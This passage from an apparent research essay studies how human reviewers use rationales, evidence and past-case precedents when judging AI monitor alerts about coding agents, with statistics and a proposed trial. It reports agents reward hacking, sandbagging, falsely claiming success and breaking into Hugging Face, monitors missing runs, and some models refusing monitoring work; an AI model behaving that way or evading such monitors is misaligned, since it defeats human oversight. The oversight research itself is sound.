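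At the rates above, the full output would produce more correct decisions than quotations alone only if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. It was right on only 60.5% of the sentences that reached people. Routing therefore makes rationales more dangerous, because it sends reviewers the cases where the reasoning is most likely to be wrong. An alert queue with many false alerts would have the same effect.

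People relied too much on the AI despite warnings and a financial incentive. The displays warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. People who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement still did much worse on the cases it got wrong than unassisted people offered the same bonus. With the bonus, the benefit of quotations was also smaller and no longer statistically significant (72.4% against 68.9%).

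Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, so a person who sees only the quotations can draw the right one. But every display slowed people down, and displays with quotations or search results slowed them more than most others did.

### The effect of practice

The researchers repeated the quotation display with 264 people to get enough answers for a majority vote. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. This brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no assistance.

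The quotations may have contributed little to those two points. People from the earlier experiments could take part again, and the comparison used unassisted answers from the first experiment. In a later round, people from the same pool individually scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences without assistance, up from 67.3% and close to the 75.1% that individuals had scored with quotations. Practice or weaker participants dropping out could therefore explain most of the improvement.

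By that later round, quotations made no significant difference. The combined system was right on 90.3% of sentences when people had no assistance and 90.5% when they saw quotations. Showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

Professional alert reviewers are more like these practised participants than like the beginners. The experiment gives little reason to expect that showing them evidence alone would help, but good reason to avoid showing them the monitor's full argument. However, the online workers could search the web themselves. A display that retrieves an agent's logs could stay useful much longer if reviewers have no easy way to find them.

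### Sources, rationales and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested a more familiar display, an AI answer with links underneath. They gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions, along with answers from a fictional AI, Theta, that was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting reasons, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Every participant saw all four combinations.

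| People's accuracy | Answer only | Rationale | Sources | Rationale and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Rationales made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but adding a rationale removed most of the benefit on wrong answers. At these rates, sources with a rationale would work better than sources alone if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time.

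When the AI was wrong, participants scored low partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so many participants already leaned towards the wrong answer. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and a company can't assume the same of the sources its own system retrieves.

Participants opened at least one source on about 26% of the questions that offered them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so this comparison can't show how much reading them helped.

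Three of the twelve rationales for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One, for example, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3% of the time when they saw a contradictory rationale and 16.7% when they saw a consistent one. About 70% therefore accepted a wrong answer despite the contradiction in its rationale. The contradictions occurred by chance and on only three questions, so those questions may simply have been easier.

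People may use evidence more if it is already on the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people claims from fact-checking websites, along with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open without leaving the page. One group saw only this, a second also saw a rationale for the verdict, and a third also saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain. In all three groups, people most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. People used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but returned to the documents when the explanation seemed inadequate.

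These findings mainly cover what people consulted and found useful, which can differ from what improves decisions. In pilot sessions for the study, Warren and colleagues asked people to judge the claims themselves and set no time limit, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and allowed five minutes per claim. A company could get more independent checking from reviewers by asking "What happened here?" instead of "Is this alert right?", but only if it also gave them enough time to investigate.

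### Rationales that readers cannot check

Online workers can look up a fact more easily than they can check a page of advanced physics. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how people judge answers that are hard to check. Each of 125 high school graduates judged eight AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

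The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One showed only the answer. Each of the others added the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated while working on the problem), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
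| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this only in part. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the rise for wrong answers was under four points. With about 100 decisions per figure, that rise could easily be chance, and so could the seven-point fall with arguments on both sides. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Its d′ was 0.57, compared with 0.54 for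 arguments on both sides and 0.16 for the answer alone.

People called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the reasoning trace only 56.5% of the time. Yet they judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% when they found the trace unhelpful. A confusing trace may have been a sign that the model was struggling, which a smooth summary would hide.

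The DeepMind experiment also tested a display with arguments on both sides, which didn't help. That display contained twice as much text as any other, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored it. They also hadn't trained their model to argue both sides. A short statement of the best case against the verdict might work better than two full essays.

### A test where rationales helped

The strongest evidence for rationales comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each question came with an answer from ChatGPT-5, and six of the ten answers were right. Twenty students saw each display.

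| Display | Accuracy | Agreed when AI right | Found the right answer when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's rationale | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the AI's rationales used more of its good advice and were the only group to beat its 60% accuracy. They also caught more of its mistakes, deciding correctly in 38 of 80 cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 22 of 80 without the rationales. That difference is about two and a half times its standard error if we treat the decisions as independent. The experiment had no unaided group, so we can't tell whether students would have caught more of the mistakes without the AI.

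For these rationales, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two about every answer option, not only the one it chose, explaining how each related to the argument in the question. The display could therefore include a fair account of the right answer even when the AI was wrong. A monitor's rationale usually explains only why it flagged an item. To copy the successful design, the monitor would have to give its best reasons both for flagging the item and for clearing it.

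The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern. In an experiment with 27 students, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared, and was 48.8% after an explanation followed. Only the explanation raised their confidence. In a second experiment, with 100 students, people correctly answered 16.2% of the puzzles the AI got wrong when they saw written rationales and 37.5% when they saw probabilities, though the difference between displays narrowly missed statistical significance.

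Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal logic better than they suit pictures. But the two tasks also used different models, and the rationales for the puzzles covered only the chosen answer, so the medium may not be the main reason for the difference.

### What makes a mistake checkable

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of how well a rationale lets a reader tell whether an answer is right, which they call error verifiability. They first sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the rationale. They then calculate how often readers judge each group correctly with the rationale, and take the average:

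V = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

Here v_FP covers wrong answers the reader would otherwise accept, and v_TN covers wrong answers the reader would otherwise reject. For right answers, v_FN covers those the reader would otherwise reject, and v_TP covers those the reader would otherwise accept. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 questions and its rationales persuade a reader to accept every answer. The reader is right 90% of the time, but V is only (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, the score for guessing.

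Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models' rationales tended to score lower on verifiability, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Training a model on people's preferences had a similar effect. On school arithmetic problems, it lowered one model's v_FP from 0.72 to 0.60, perhaps because it made wrong explanations as polished as right ones. Most of these results come from language models acting as the readers. In a small human test, 19 undergraduates judged mathematics answers correctly 83.6% of the time without rationales and 80.9% with them, a difference of four decisions out of 152. The students could mostly do the mathematics themselves, so the rationales added little.

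The researchers tried several ways to improve the rationales, and what worked depended on the subject. Rewriting them in a simpler or more structured style gave no consistent benefit. For mathematics, it helped to compare a solution with several alternatives and rewrite the rationale to point out where they disagreed. This raised V by 0.02 to 0.08 for each of the three models on both sets of problems. The same method didn't reliably help with factual questions, where results improved only when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text.

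A reader can test a calculation by following its steps. A factual claim, such as the population of Brazil, may be false without contradicting anything around it, so the reader needs information from elsewhere. This difference helps explain the conflicting results. An LSAT question contains the argument that its rationale discusses, so a careful student can check one against the other. The DeepMind participants needed information beyond the AI's reasoning to tell whether a sentence was true. The exam problems could in principle be checked, but few participants had the skill to check them.

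An alert about an agent mixes both kinds of claim. According to the rationale for the "customer_exports" alert, the agent deleted customer data and nothing in the request allowed it. A reviewer can check the request in the transcript and see at step 12 that the agent created the directory itself. But the transcript won't show whether the developer gave permission in a separate conversation. In a 200-step session, even a checkable claim may take too long to check. Citing a step number for every claim would make the monitor's rationales easier to check, provided reviewers opened the steps more often than Kim and colleagues' participants opened sources.

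### Detailed accounts and automated overseers

Rationales can have a different effect when another language model reads them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues found that model overseers rejected more correct work when they were given more detailed accounts of how it had been checked. Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one, while the models' ability to tell correct work from incorrect work (d′) hardly changed. Two Claude models were affected much less than the other three.

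The overseer's stated reason for about 60% of the wrongful rejections was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review stopped the overseer from giving this reason. When the account was most detailed, it also eliminated roughly a third to a half of the wrongful rejections by the three susceptible models. But these models still rejected more as the amount of detail increased.

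The result could matter to a company that uses a second model to filter its monitor's flags before human reviewers see them, though it does not concern the reviewers themselves. A long rationale might lead the second model to discard true flags. The company could check for this by testing the filter with and without the rationale.

### Is a precedent evidence or an argument?

A precedent can't prove that an alert is wrong, because it concerns a different event, whereas a quotation can show directly that a sentence is false. But like a quotation, a precedent is a record of something that happened, and it leaves the reader to draw the conclusion.

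A more practical way to classify it is by its effect on people's decisions. In the DeepMind experiment, evidence and the full argument both helped when the AI was right, but only the full argument did harm when it was wrong. In the income study, people with precedents accepted much more of the AI's good advice and caught about as many of its mistakes as they had alone, whereas highlighted features roughly halved the number they caught. By this test, precedents with outcomes behaved like evidence, and the highlights like an argument for the verdict. The similar bird photographs, which had no outcomes, were closer to an argument, since they made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

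How a system selects precedents probably matters as much as what they contain. The DeepMind fact-checker looked for contradictions as well as support. A system that retrieves only past items with the same verdict gives reviewers one-sided evidence, even if every item is genuine. An impartial search can also return a misleading set, as it did in the income study when the AI was wrong but had been right about both neighbouring cases.

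Reviewers of alerts also differ from the people who saw only quotations, because reviewers already know the monitor's verdict unless the company hides it until they have recorded their own. Their situation is closer to Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which people who saw the AI's answer beside its sources caught more of its mistakes than people who saw only the answer. Evidence can apparently still help when the verdict is visible, but nobody has tested whether similar past cases can.

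Routing uncertain alerts to reviewers could make precedents less useful, because these alerts probably resemble past cases that the monitor sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. People in the income and occupation tasks caught few of the AI's mistakes when its record on similar cases was mixed. A display that worked well on a random sample of alerts might therefore do much worse on the uncertain ones.

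For those alerts, a similar past case may be most useful for pointing reviewers to direct evidence, such as the kind of log that settled the earlier case.

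## Alerts on AI agents: building and testing a precedent display

A precedent display for alerts about agents would have few confirmed outcomes to draw on, because harmful runs are rare (a run is one session of an agent's work) and people read only a tiny share of what monitors flag. The display therefore needs to show counts of past outcomes as well as individual cases, and to warn reviewers when it has no similar case. It must also distinguish reviewers' unverified decisions from confirmed outcomes. Nobody appears to have tested such a display, but a study with about 60 reviewers could compare it with attributions, rationales and the record alone.

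### What reaches a reviewer today

People review very little of what AI monitors check. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent the more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, infer from OpenAI's figures that 0.001% to 0.01% of coding runs went to human review. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Automated filters and AI-written summaries narrow these down, and people read about 50.

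Reviewers see only one flag in 2,000, so an explanation shown to them can't affect the other 1,999. The case file also grows slowly, because fifty reviews a week add only 2,600 cases a year even if every review ends in a confirmed outcome. The voting system for RedNote posts did much worse when its library shrank from 40,000 cases to 1,000.

Outsiders know little about how well the human reviewers perform. GovAI notes that OpenAI's monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about their offline monitoring.

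More is known about the monitors. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 agent transcripts and published 7,179 of them. Some of the transcripts show reward hacking (cheating on a task) or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while flagging 5% of the good ones. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. (Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to do the job.)

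A 5% false-alarm rate is high when most runs are good. If 100 runs in 10,000 are bad and a monitor with that rate catches them all, it also produces 495 false alerts, so only 17% of its alerts are true. OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study, which would make 40% of alerts true.

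The real proportion depends on how common the behaviour is, which varies widely. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to look for agents that overstated their success, and found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 public coding sessions but only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) shows what happens as a company flags more runs. It tests a simple classifier for detecting "false success", where an agent reports that it has finished a task but the system's records show that it hasn't. About 7% of the customer-service runs tested were false successes. The last column below is calculated from the others.

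| Runs flagged | False successes caught | Alerts that were true | True among the extra alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | – |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 28% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 12% |

Going from 10% to 20% catches another sixth of the false successes, but nearly nine in ten of the added alerts are false. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same trade-off between misses and false alarms in most of the 22 language models it tested as monitors.

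Advani also reports that the classifier catches four to eight times as many false successes as the best language-model judge at the same flag rate. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that about 45% of the runs in its test were false successes, against 7% in the classifier's. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of them, so the judge's 13% is better than it looks. The classifier was still better at ranking false successes above good runs (0.83 against 0.64, where 0.5 is chance), but the judges were models from 2024 and 2025.

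### A queue of 278 alerts

Much depends on the reviewer, as an invented example shows. Agents complete 10,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. The monitor flags 80 of the bad runs and 2% of the 9,900 good ones, producing 198 false alerts. Reviewers therefore get 278 alerts, of which 80 (29%) are true.

Suppose reviewers with display A uphold 95% of true alerts and 40% of false ones, while reviewers with display B uphold 90% and 20%. The company could also skip review and treat every alert as true.

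| | Display A | Display B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts dismissed | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| False alerts upheld | 79 | 40 | 198 |
| Total errors | 83 | 48 | 198 |
| Upheld alerts that are true | 49% | 64% | 29% |

Reviewers make far fewer errors with display B and are better at telling true alerts from false ones (d′ = 2.12 against 1.90 with display A). With display A, they uphold four more true alerts, but also about 40 more false ones. Display A is better if dismissing a true alert is more than about ten times as bad as upholding a false one. If it is more than about 30 times as bad, the company should investigate all 278 alerts.

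Estimates of this ratio are mostly guesses. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models people who approve or reject agents' commands. It treats letting a catastrophic command through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and letting through a command that only needed approval as five times as bad. For the invented queue, the best policy is no review at a ratio of 50 and display B at a ratio of five. A company should therefore decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm for each kind of alert before it compares displays. Otherwise, it may choose the display with the fewest errors by default.

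### The twenty runs nobody sees

Neither display helps with the 20 bad runs that the monitor cleared. Including those 20, the company misses 24 of the 100 bad runs with display A and 28 with display B. Raising the monitor's catch rate from 80% to 85% while keeping display B would reduce misses slightly more than switching to display A.

To find bad runs that the monitor missed, reviewers have to read some of the 9,722 runs it cleared. A random sample of 500 would contain about one bad run on average, with roughly a one in three chance of containing none. Reviewers would have to read about 1,350 for a 95% chance of finding at least one in the sample.

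The company can do better by sampling more heavily where it expects misses, such as among runs that the monitor scored just below its threshold. But as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, estimates from such a sample describe real performance only after the company reweights them to match the actual mix of cases.

Suppose reviewers read 250 of the 1,000 most suspicious cleared runs and 250 of the other 8,722. They find three bad runs in the suspicious group and none in the other. Weighting each group's rate by the group's size gives an estimate of 12 missed runs, whereas treating the 500 as one random sample would give 58. The estimate of 12 is still uncertain, because finding no bad runs among 250 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.2% in the larger group, or roughly 100 more missed runs.

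These misses can also end up on file as harmless precedents. METR presumed that 8,229 of its runs were benign without having anyone review them, and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. The error rate may be lower for ordinary work, because METR collected runs partly by looking for anomalous scores. But if a company drew its harmless precedents from a file with a 6% error rate and displayed three at a time, about 17% of displays would include at least one mislabeled precedent.

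### What to store about a past run

For the "customer_exports" alert, the display might compare the present run with the two precedents like this:

| | Present alert | Harmful precedent | Harmless precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Repair a failing test | Fix a build | Tidy up a test suite |
| Action | Deleted "customer_exports" | Deleted a backup directory | Deleted a folder of test files |
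| Monitor's verdict at the time | Flagged | Flagged | Cleared |
| Today's monitor on the same run | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Confirmed outcome | Unknown | Only copy lost | Nothing lost |
| Fact that decided it | To be found | No other copy existed | The agent had made the files |
| How investigators knew | – | Storage records | An earlier command in the run |

The last two rows are the most useful, because they suggest what to check and where to look.

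The display includes a row for today's monitor because companies keep changing their monitors. In the income study, people gained most from seeing that the AI had been wrong about similar cases, but a mistake by last year's monitor may not help reviewers judge this year's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about outside audits of internal monitoring, whose findings can quickly become outdated as the set-up changes. Running the current monitor on the stored runs would keep the display up to date, provided the company leaves out any runs it used to train that monitor.

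The file should also include the agent's written reasoning, if the company has it. METR's monitors needed the reasoning to detect sandbagging, which often left no sign in the agent's output. Access to the reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking, which usually shows up in the code.

### Cutting a run down to its evidence

Nobody can compare three 200-step transcripts for every alert, so the display needs short versions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe a way to produce them that relies on the record itself instead of a written account of it:

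1. A program splits the run into units of evidence. Each unit is either a paragraph the agent wrote or a command with its result, and keeps its place in the record.
2. The program groups the units into behaviours, each with a demand, an action and a response.
3. It groups related behaviours by task, and labels the latest group "current" and the earlier ones "history".
4. A monitor reads the result and names the decisions that the user should check, with references to the evidence.

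The first three steps don't use a language model, so they can't add a false claim, though they can separate facts that belong together. One of the examples closely resembles the "customer_exports" alert because in both, an agent's clean-up risks deleting data the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. Monitors saw only the record before the objection and had to identify the decision in question. Seven of the eight models scored higher with the organised evidence than with the original record, and the average gain across all eight was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score was still only 0.52. The researchers illustrated the method's use in five research tasks but didn't measure whether it helps people make better decisions.

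A summary written by a language model would be easier to read, but it might repeat the agent's version of events. Hall and Thompson relate that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the agents' transcripts and found that it "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent". If an agent has described a deletion as routine tidying, such a summary could make a harmful run resemble harmless precedents.

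### Measuring similarity between long records

The simplest way to compare two runs is to embed each step and average the results. This nearly erases the step that matters. Suppose 199 of a run's 200 steps have the same embedding as every step of a harmless run, while the remaining step is a harmful deletion whose embedding has a similarity of 0 with the others. The cosine similarity between the two runs is then

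199 / √(199² + 1²) ≈ 0.99999

The search would treat them as the same run.

Summarising before embedding reduces the problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) had a small model describe the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts in one paragraph, then embedded the paragraphs and sorted them into 14 types. They wanted an overview of the strategies, not a set of precedents, so their paragraphs could omit a detail like step 12. For an alert, the summary should cover the flagged action and whatever led up to it.

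Another option is to compare runs part by part, using Sun and colleagues' division into demand, action and response. Suppose the backup deletion matches the present alert at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 on these parts, and the deletion of test files matches at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. The backup deletion is closer on average (0.80 against 0.77). But if a fourth part compares who made the files, scoring 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and only the deletion of test files matches, that case becomes the closer one (0.83 against 0.60).

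The company can use the stored facts that decided past cases to choose which parts to add to the similarity measure. To test the measure, it can hide each stored case's outcome and check whether the most similar cases predict that outcome better than the overall rate of harm does. Even a good measure can't distinguish between identical alerts.

In this example, software could identify who made the directory by searching the transcript for the first mention of its name. That search would return step 12, which settles the alert without any precedents. The display should put evidence like this first. Precedents are more useful when nobody knew in advance what to search for.

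Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that auditors can detect some failures only by analysing several runs together. For example, ten small deletions in ten sessions might add up to a lost archive. The display could list recent runs on the same files, but separately from the precedents, because those runs may be part of the same incident as the alert.

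### Counts beside the pair

A display with one harmful case and one harmless one, like the pairing in the X-ray study, would look the same whether 2 or 45 of the 50 most similar alerts had turned out to be harmful. Reviewers who see one case of each kind may even infer that the new alert is equally likely to be harmful or harmless.

A line of text can correct this, such as "Of the 50 most similar past alerts, 9 were harmful and 41 were harmless." If all 50 cases were alerts, the line also gives the monitor's record on them, since it was right about 9 and wrong about 41. If some were runs the monitor cleared, the display needs to give the monitor's record separately from the counts of harmful and harmless cases.

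The count can mislead reviewers if some alerts are more likely to be investigated than others. Suppose investigators follow up every alert that reviewers uphold but only one in ten that they dismiss. If the 9 harmful cases all came from upheld alerts and the 41 harmless ones from dismissed alerts, those 41 represent about 410 dismissed alerts. The share of similar alerts that were harmful is then about 2%, not 18%. The company should either weight the counts to correct for this or show the reviewer how many similar alerts were investigated and how many were not.

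Counts can also lead reviewers to dismiss alerts without opening them. A reviewer who sees that 41 of 50 similar alerts were harmless, and dismisses every alert of that kind, will miss all the harmful ones. Counts mainly change how willing reviewers are to uphold an alert. Reviewers still need the facts of the cases to tell a harmful deletion from a harmless one with the same count.

### When the file has no real match

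A search always returns the nearest past cases, even when they aren't very similar to the new one. When an agent misbehaves in a new way, the nearest cases may all be harmless, and the display would then reassure reviewers about the kind of run that most needs their attention.

The company can set a minimum similarity and show "no close precedent" when no past case reaches it, as RedNote's system did when it sent unmatched posts to a person. The company should set separate minimums for harmful and harmless cases, and state how many cases of each kind were searched. If the file holds only 12 confirmed harmful runs, finding no match among them means very little.

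Invented cases could fill the gap. METR did something similar for its dataset: it found no severe natural examples of sandbagging, so it instructed models to misbehave. It warns that these prompted examples are often obvious and may lack realism. A subtle real case could look innocent next to a blatant invented one. Language models showed this kind of contrast effect with refund requests, approving them less often when the past cases deserved approval. Invented cases may be useful for training reviewers, but a display that includes them should label them clearly and leave them out of the counts.

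### Mistakes that return as precedents

Reviewers' own decisions may be the worst source of bad precedents. In the invented queue, reviewers with display A uphold 76 true alerts and 79 false ones. If the company records these decisions as the true outcomes, 51% of its "harmful" precedents are harmless. With display B, 35% are. Dismissals are wrong much less often, 3% of the time with display A and 5% with display B, because most alerts were false to begin with.

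The next false alert of the same kind will then have several "harmful" neighbours. If the reviewer upholds it, it joins them. Whether the errors grow depends on three numbers: how many later alerts display the wrong precedent (n), how often it causes a wrong decision (p), and what share of those decisions enter the file (q). Each wrong precedent creates on average

R = n × p × q

new ones. If a wrong precedent appears with ten later alerts, misleads the reviewer on 15% of them and every decision enters the file, R is 1.5 and the errors multiply. If independent checks keep out four-fifths of the wrong decisions, R is 0.3 and the errors die out. The values are invented, but they show that the checks don't have to be perfect.

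In an independent check, somebody establishes what happened from evidence such as storage records, preferably without seeing the monitor's verdict or the first reviewer's decision. Decisions that haven't been checked this way can stay in the file as long as the display doesn't call them outcomes or count them. The company should also record which precedents appeared with each alert so that, when investigators correct an outcome, the company can reopen the decisions that the mistake may have influenced.

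This takes little work for a deleted test folder but can be very expensive for a complicated incident. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned two days on site to review the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and needed six. Their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000.

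### Shorter records or fewer alerts

Precedents add reading, and tired reviewers may stop doing it. Turan simulated this with a reviewer whose reliability r falls with the number of actions already reviewed, ℓ:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents and varied how many went to the reviewer. The system allowed the rest automatically.

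| Capacity | Safest share to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, reviewing everything was never the safest choice. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also never rests and never errs when fresh. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, whereas most alerts in a real queue may be false.

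The simulation allows a rough comparison between sending reviewers fewer items and making each item easier to review. With a capacity of 25, cutting the share reviewed from 100% to 64% lowers the danger let through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the capacity to 50 while reviewing everything lowers it to 39%. If evidence-based summaries like Sun and colleagues' let people review twice as many runs before tiring, they would reduce the danger about as much as the best possible cut in the queue, and a company could do both. Neither study shows that summaries have this effect on people. A precedent display could just as easily reduce reviewers' capacity, so there is good reason to keep each case to a few lines and to measure performance late in a session.

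### A trial of four displays

The trial would compare four displays: the record alone, the record with attributions, the record with a rationale, and the record with precedents and counts. Every display would include the monitor's verdict and let reviewers search the full transcript. A fifth display, with the counts but no cases, would add about a quarter to the work and show whether the cases contribute anything beyond the monitor's track record. The income study couldn't show this because only the participants who saw precedents learned how the AI had done before.

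The test items need known answers, and the best ones come in pairs that differ only in the deciding fact. In one version of the "customer_exports" run, the agent creates the directory at step 12, and in the other, the directory existed before the session began. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) used this kind of edit to test a detector for agents that reach an answer without doing the work. When the researchers inserted the right answer into runs that the detector had cleared, it flagged 36 of 38. When executed code wrote the same answer, it flagged only 2 of 45. Yang and colleagues offer 1,505 ready-made pairs of bad and benign responses to the same request, though many are answers to questions rather than agent runs.

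The company would run its real monitor on all the items and keep mostly those it flags, so that the false alerts are the monitor's own mistakes. It would also include a few bad runs that the monitor cleared, to test whether any display helps reviewers catch misses. No reviewer should see both versions of a run, and neither version should be in the case file. The researchers could also give a small share of precedents a wrong outcome, to measure how much a wrong precedent harms reviewers' decisions.

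The two main measures would be the share of false alerts that reviewers uphold and the share of true alerts that they dismiss. The company would decide in advance how serious each error is relative to the other and use that ratio to combine the two measures. It would also record d′, c, the time per alert, and the alert's position in the session.

Suppose the trial should be able to detect a fall in false alerts upheld from 40% to 30%. The number of decisions needed for each display is

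n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or 353 decisions. Comparing precedents with each of the other three displays requires a stricter significance level, which raises z₁ to 2.39 and n to about 470.

Decisions by the same person also resemble each other. Suppose each reviewer judges 40 alerts, of which 28 are false, and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1. If each person used only one display, the trial would need 1 + 27 × 0.1 = 3.7 times as many decisions, or 63 people per display and 252 in all. If everyone used all four displays in a balanced order, differences between people would largely cancel out, and the trial would need about 0.9 × 470 = 423 decisions per display. At seven false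 alerts per person per display, that takes 61 reviewers in all. Reviewers would carry over some of what they learned from one display to the next, but it may be impossible to find 252 people with experience of agent alerts.

Sixty-one reviewers judging 40 alerts each would still make too few decisions on true alerts. Each reviewer would see only three true alerts per display, and detecting a fall in true alerts upheld from 95% to 90% takes about 520 decisions per display. The choice between displays A and B depended on that five-point difference. It would be better to have each reviewer judge 120 alerts and keep the realistic mix, because reviewers would probably notice a higher share of true alerts and become readier to uphold everything. At ten minutes an alert, each reviewer would need 20 hours, which the researchers could split into ten sessions of 12 alerts.
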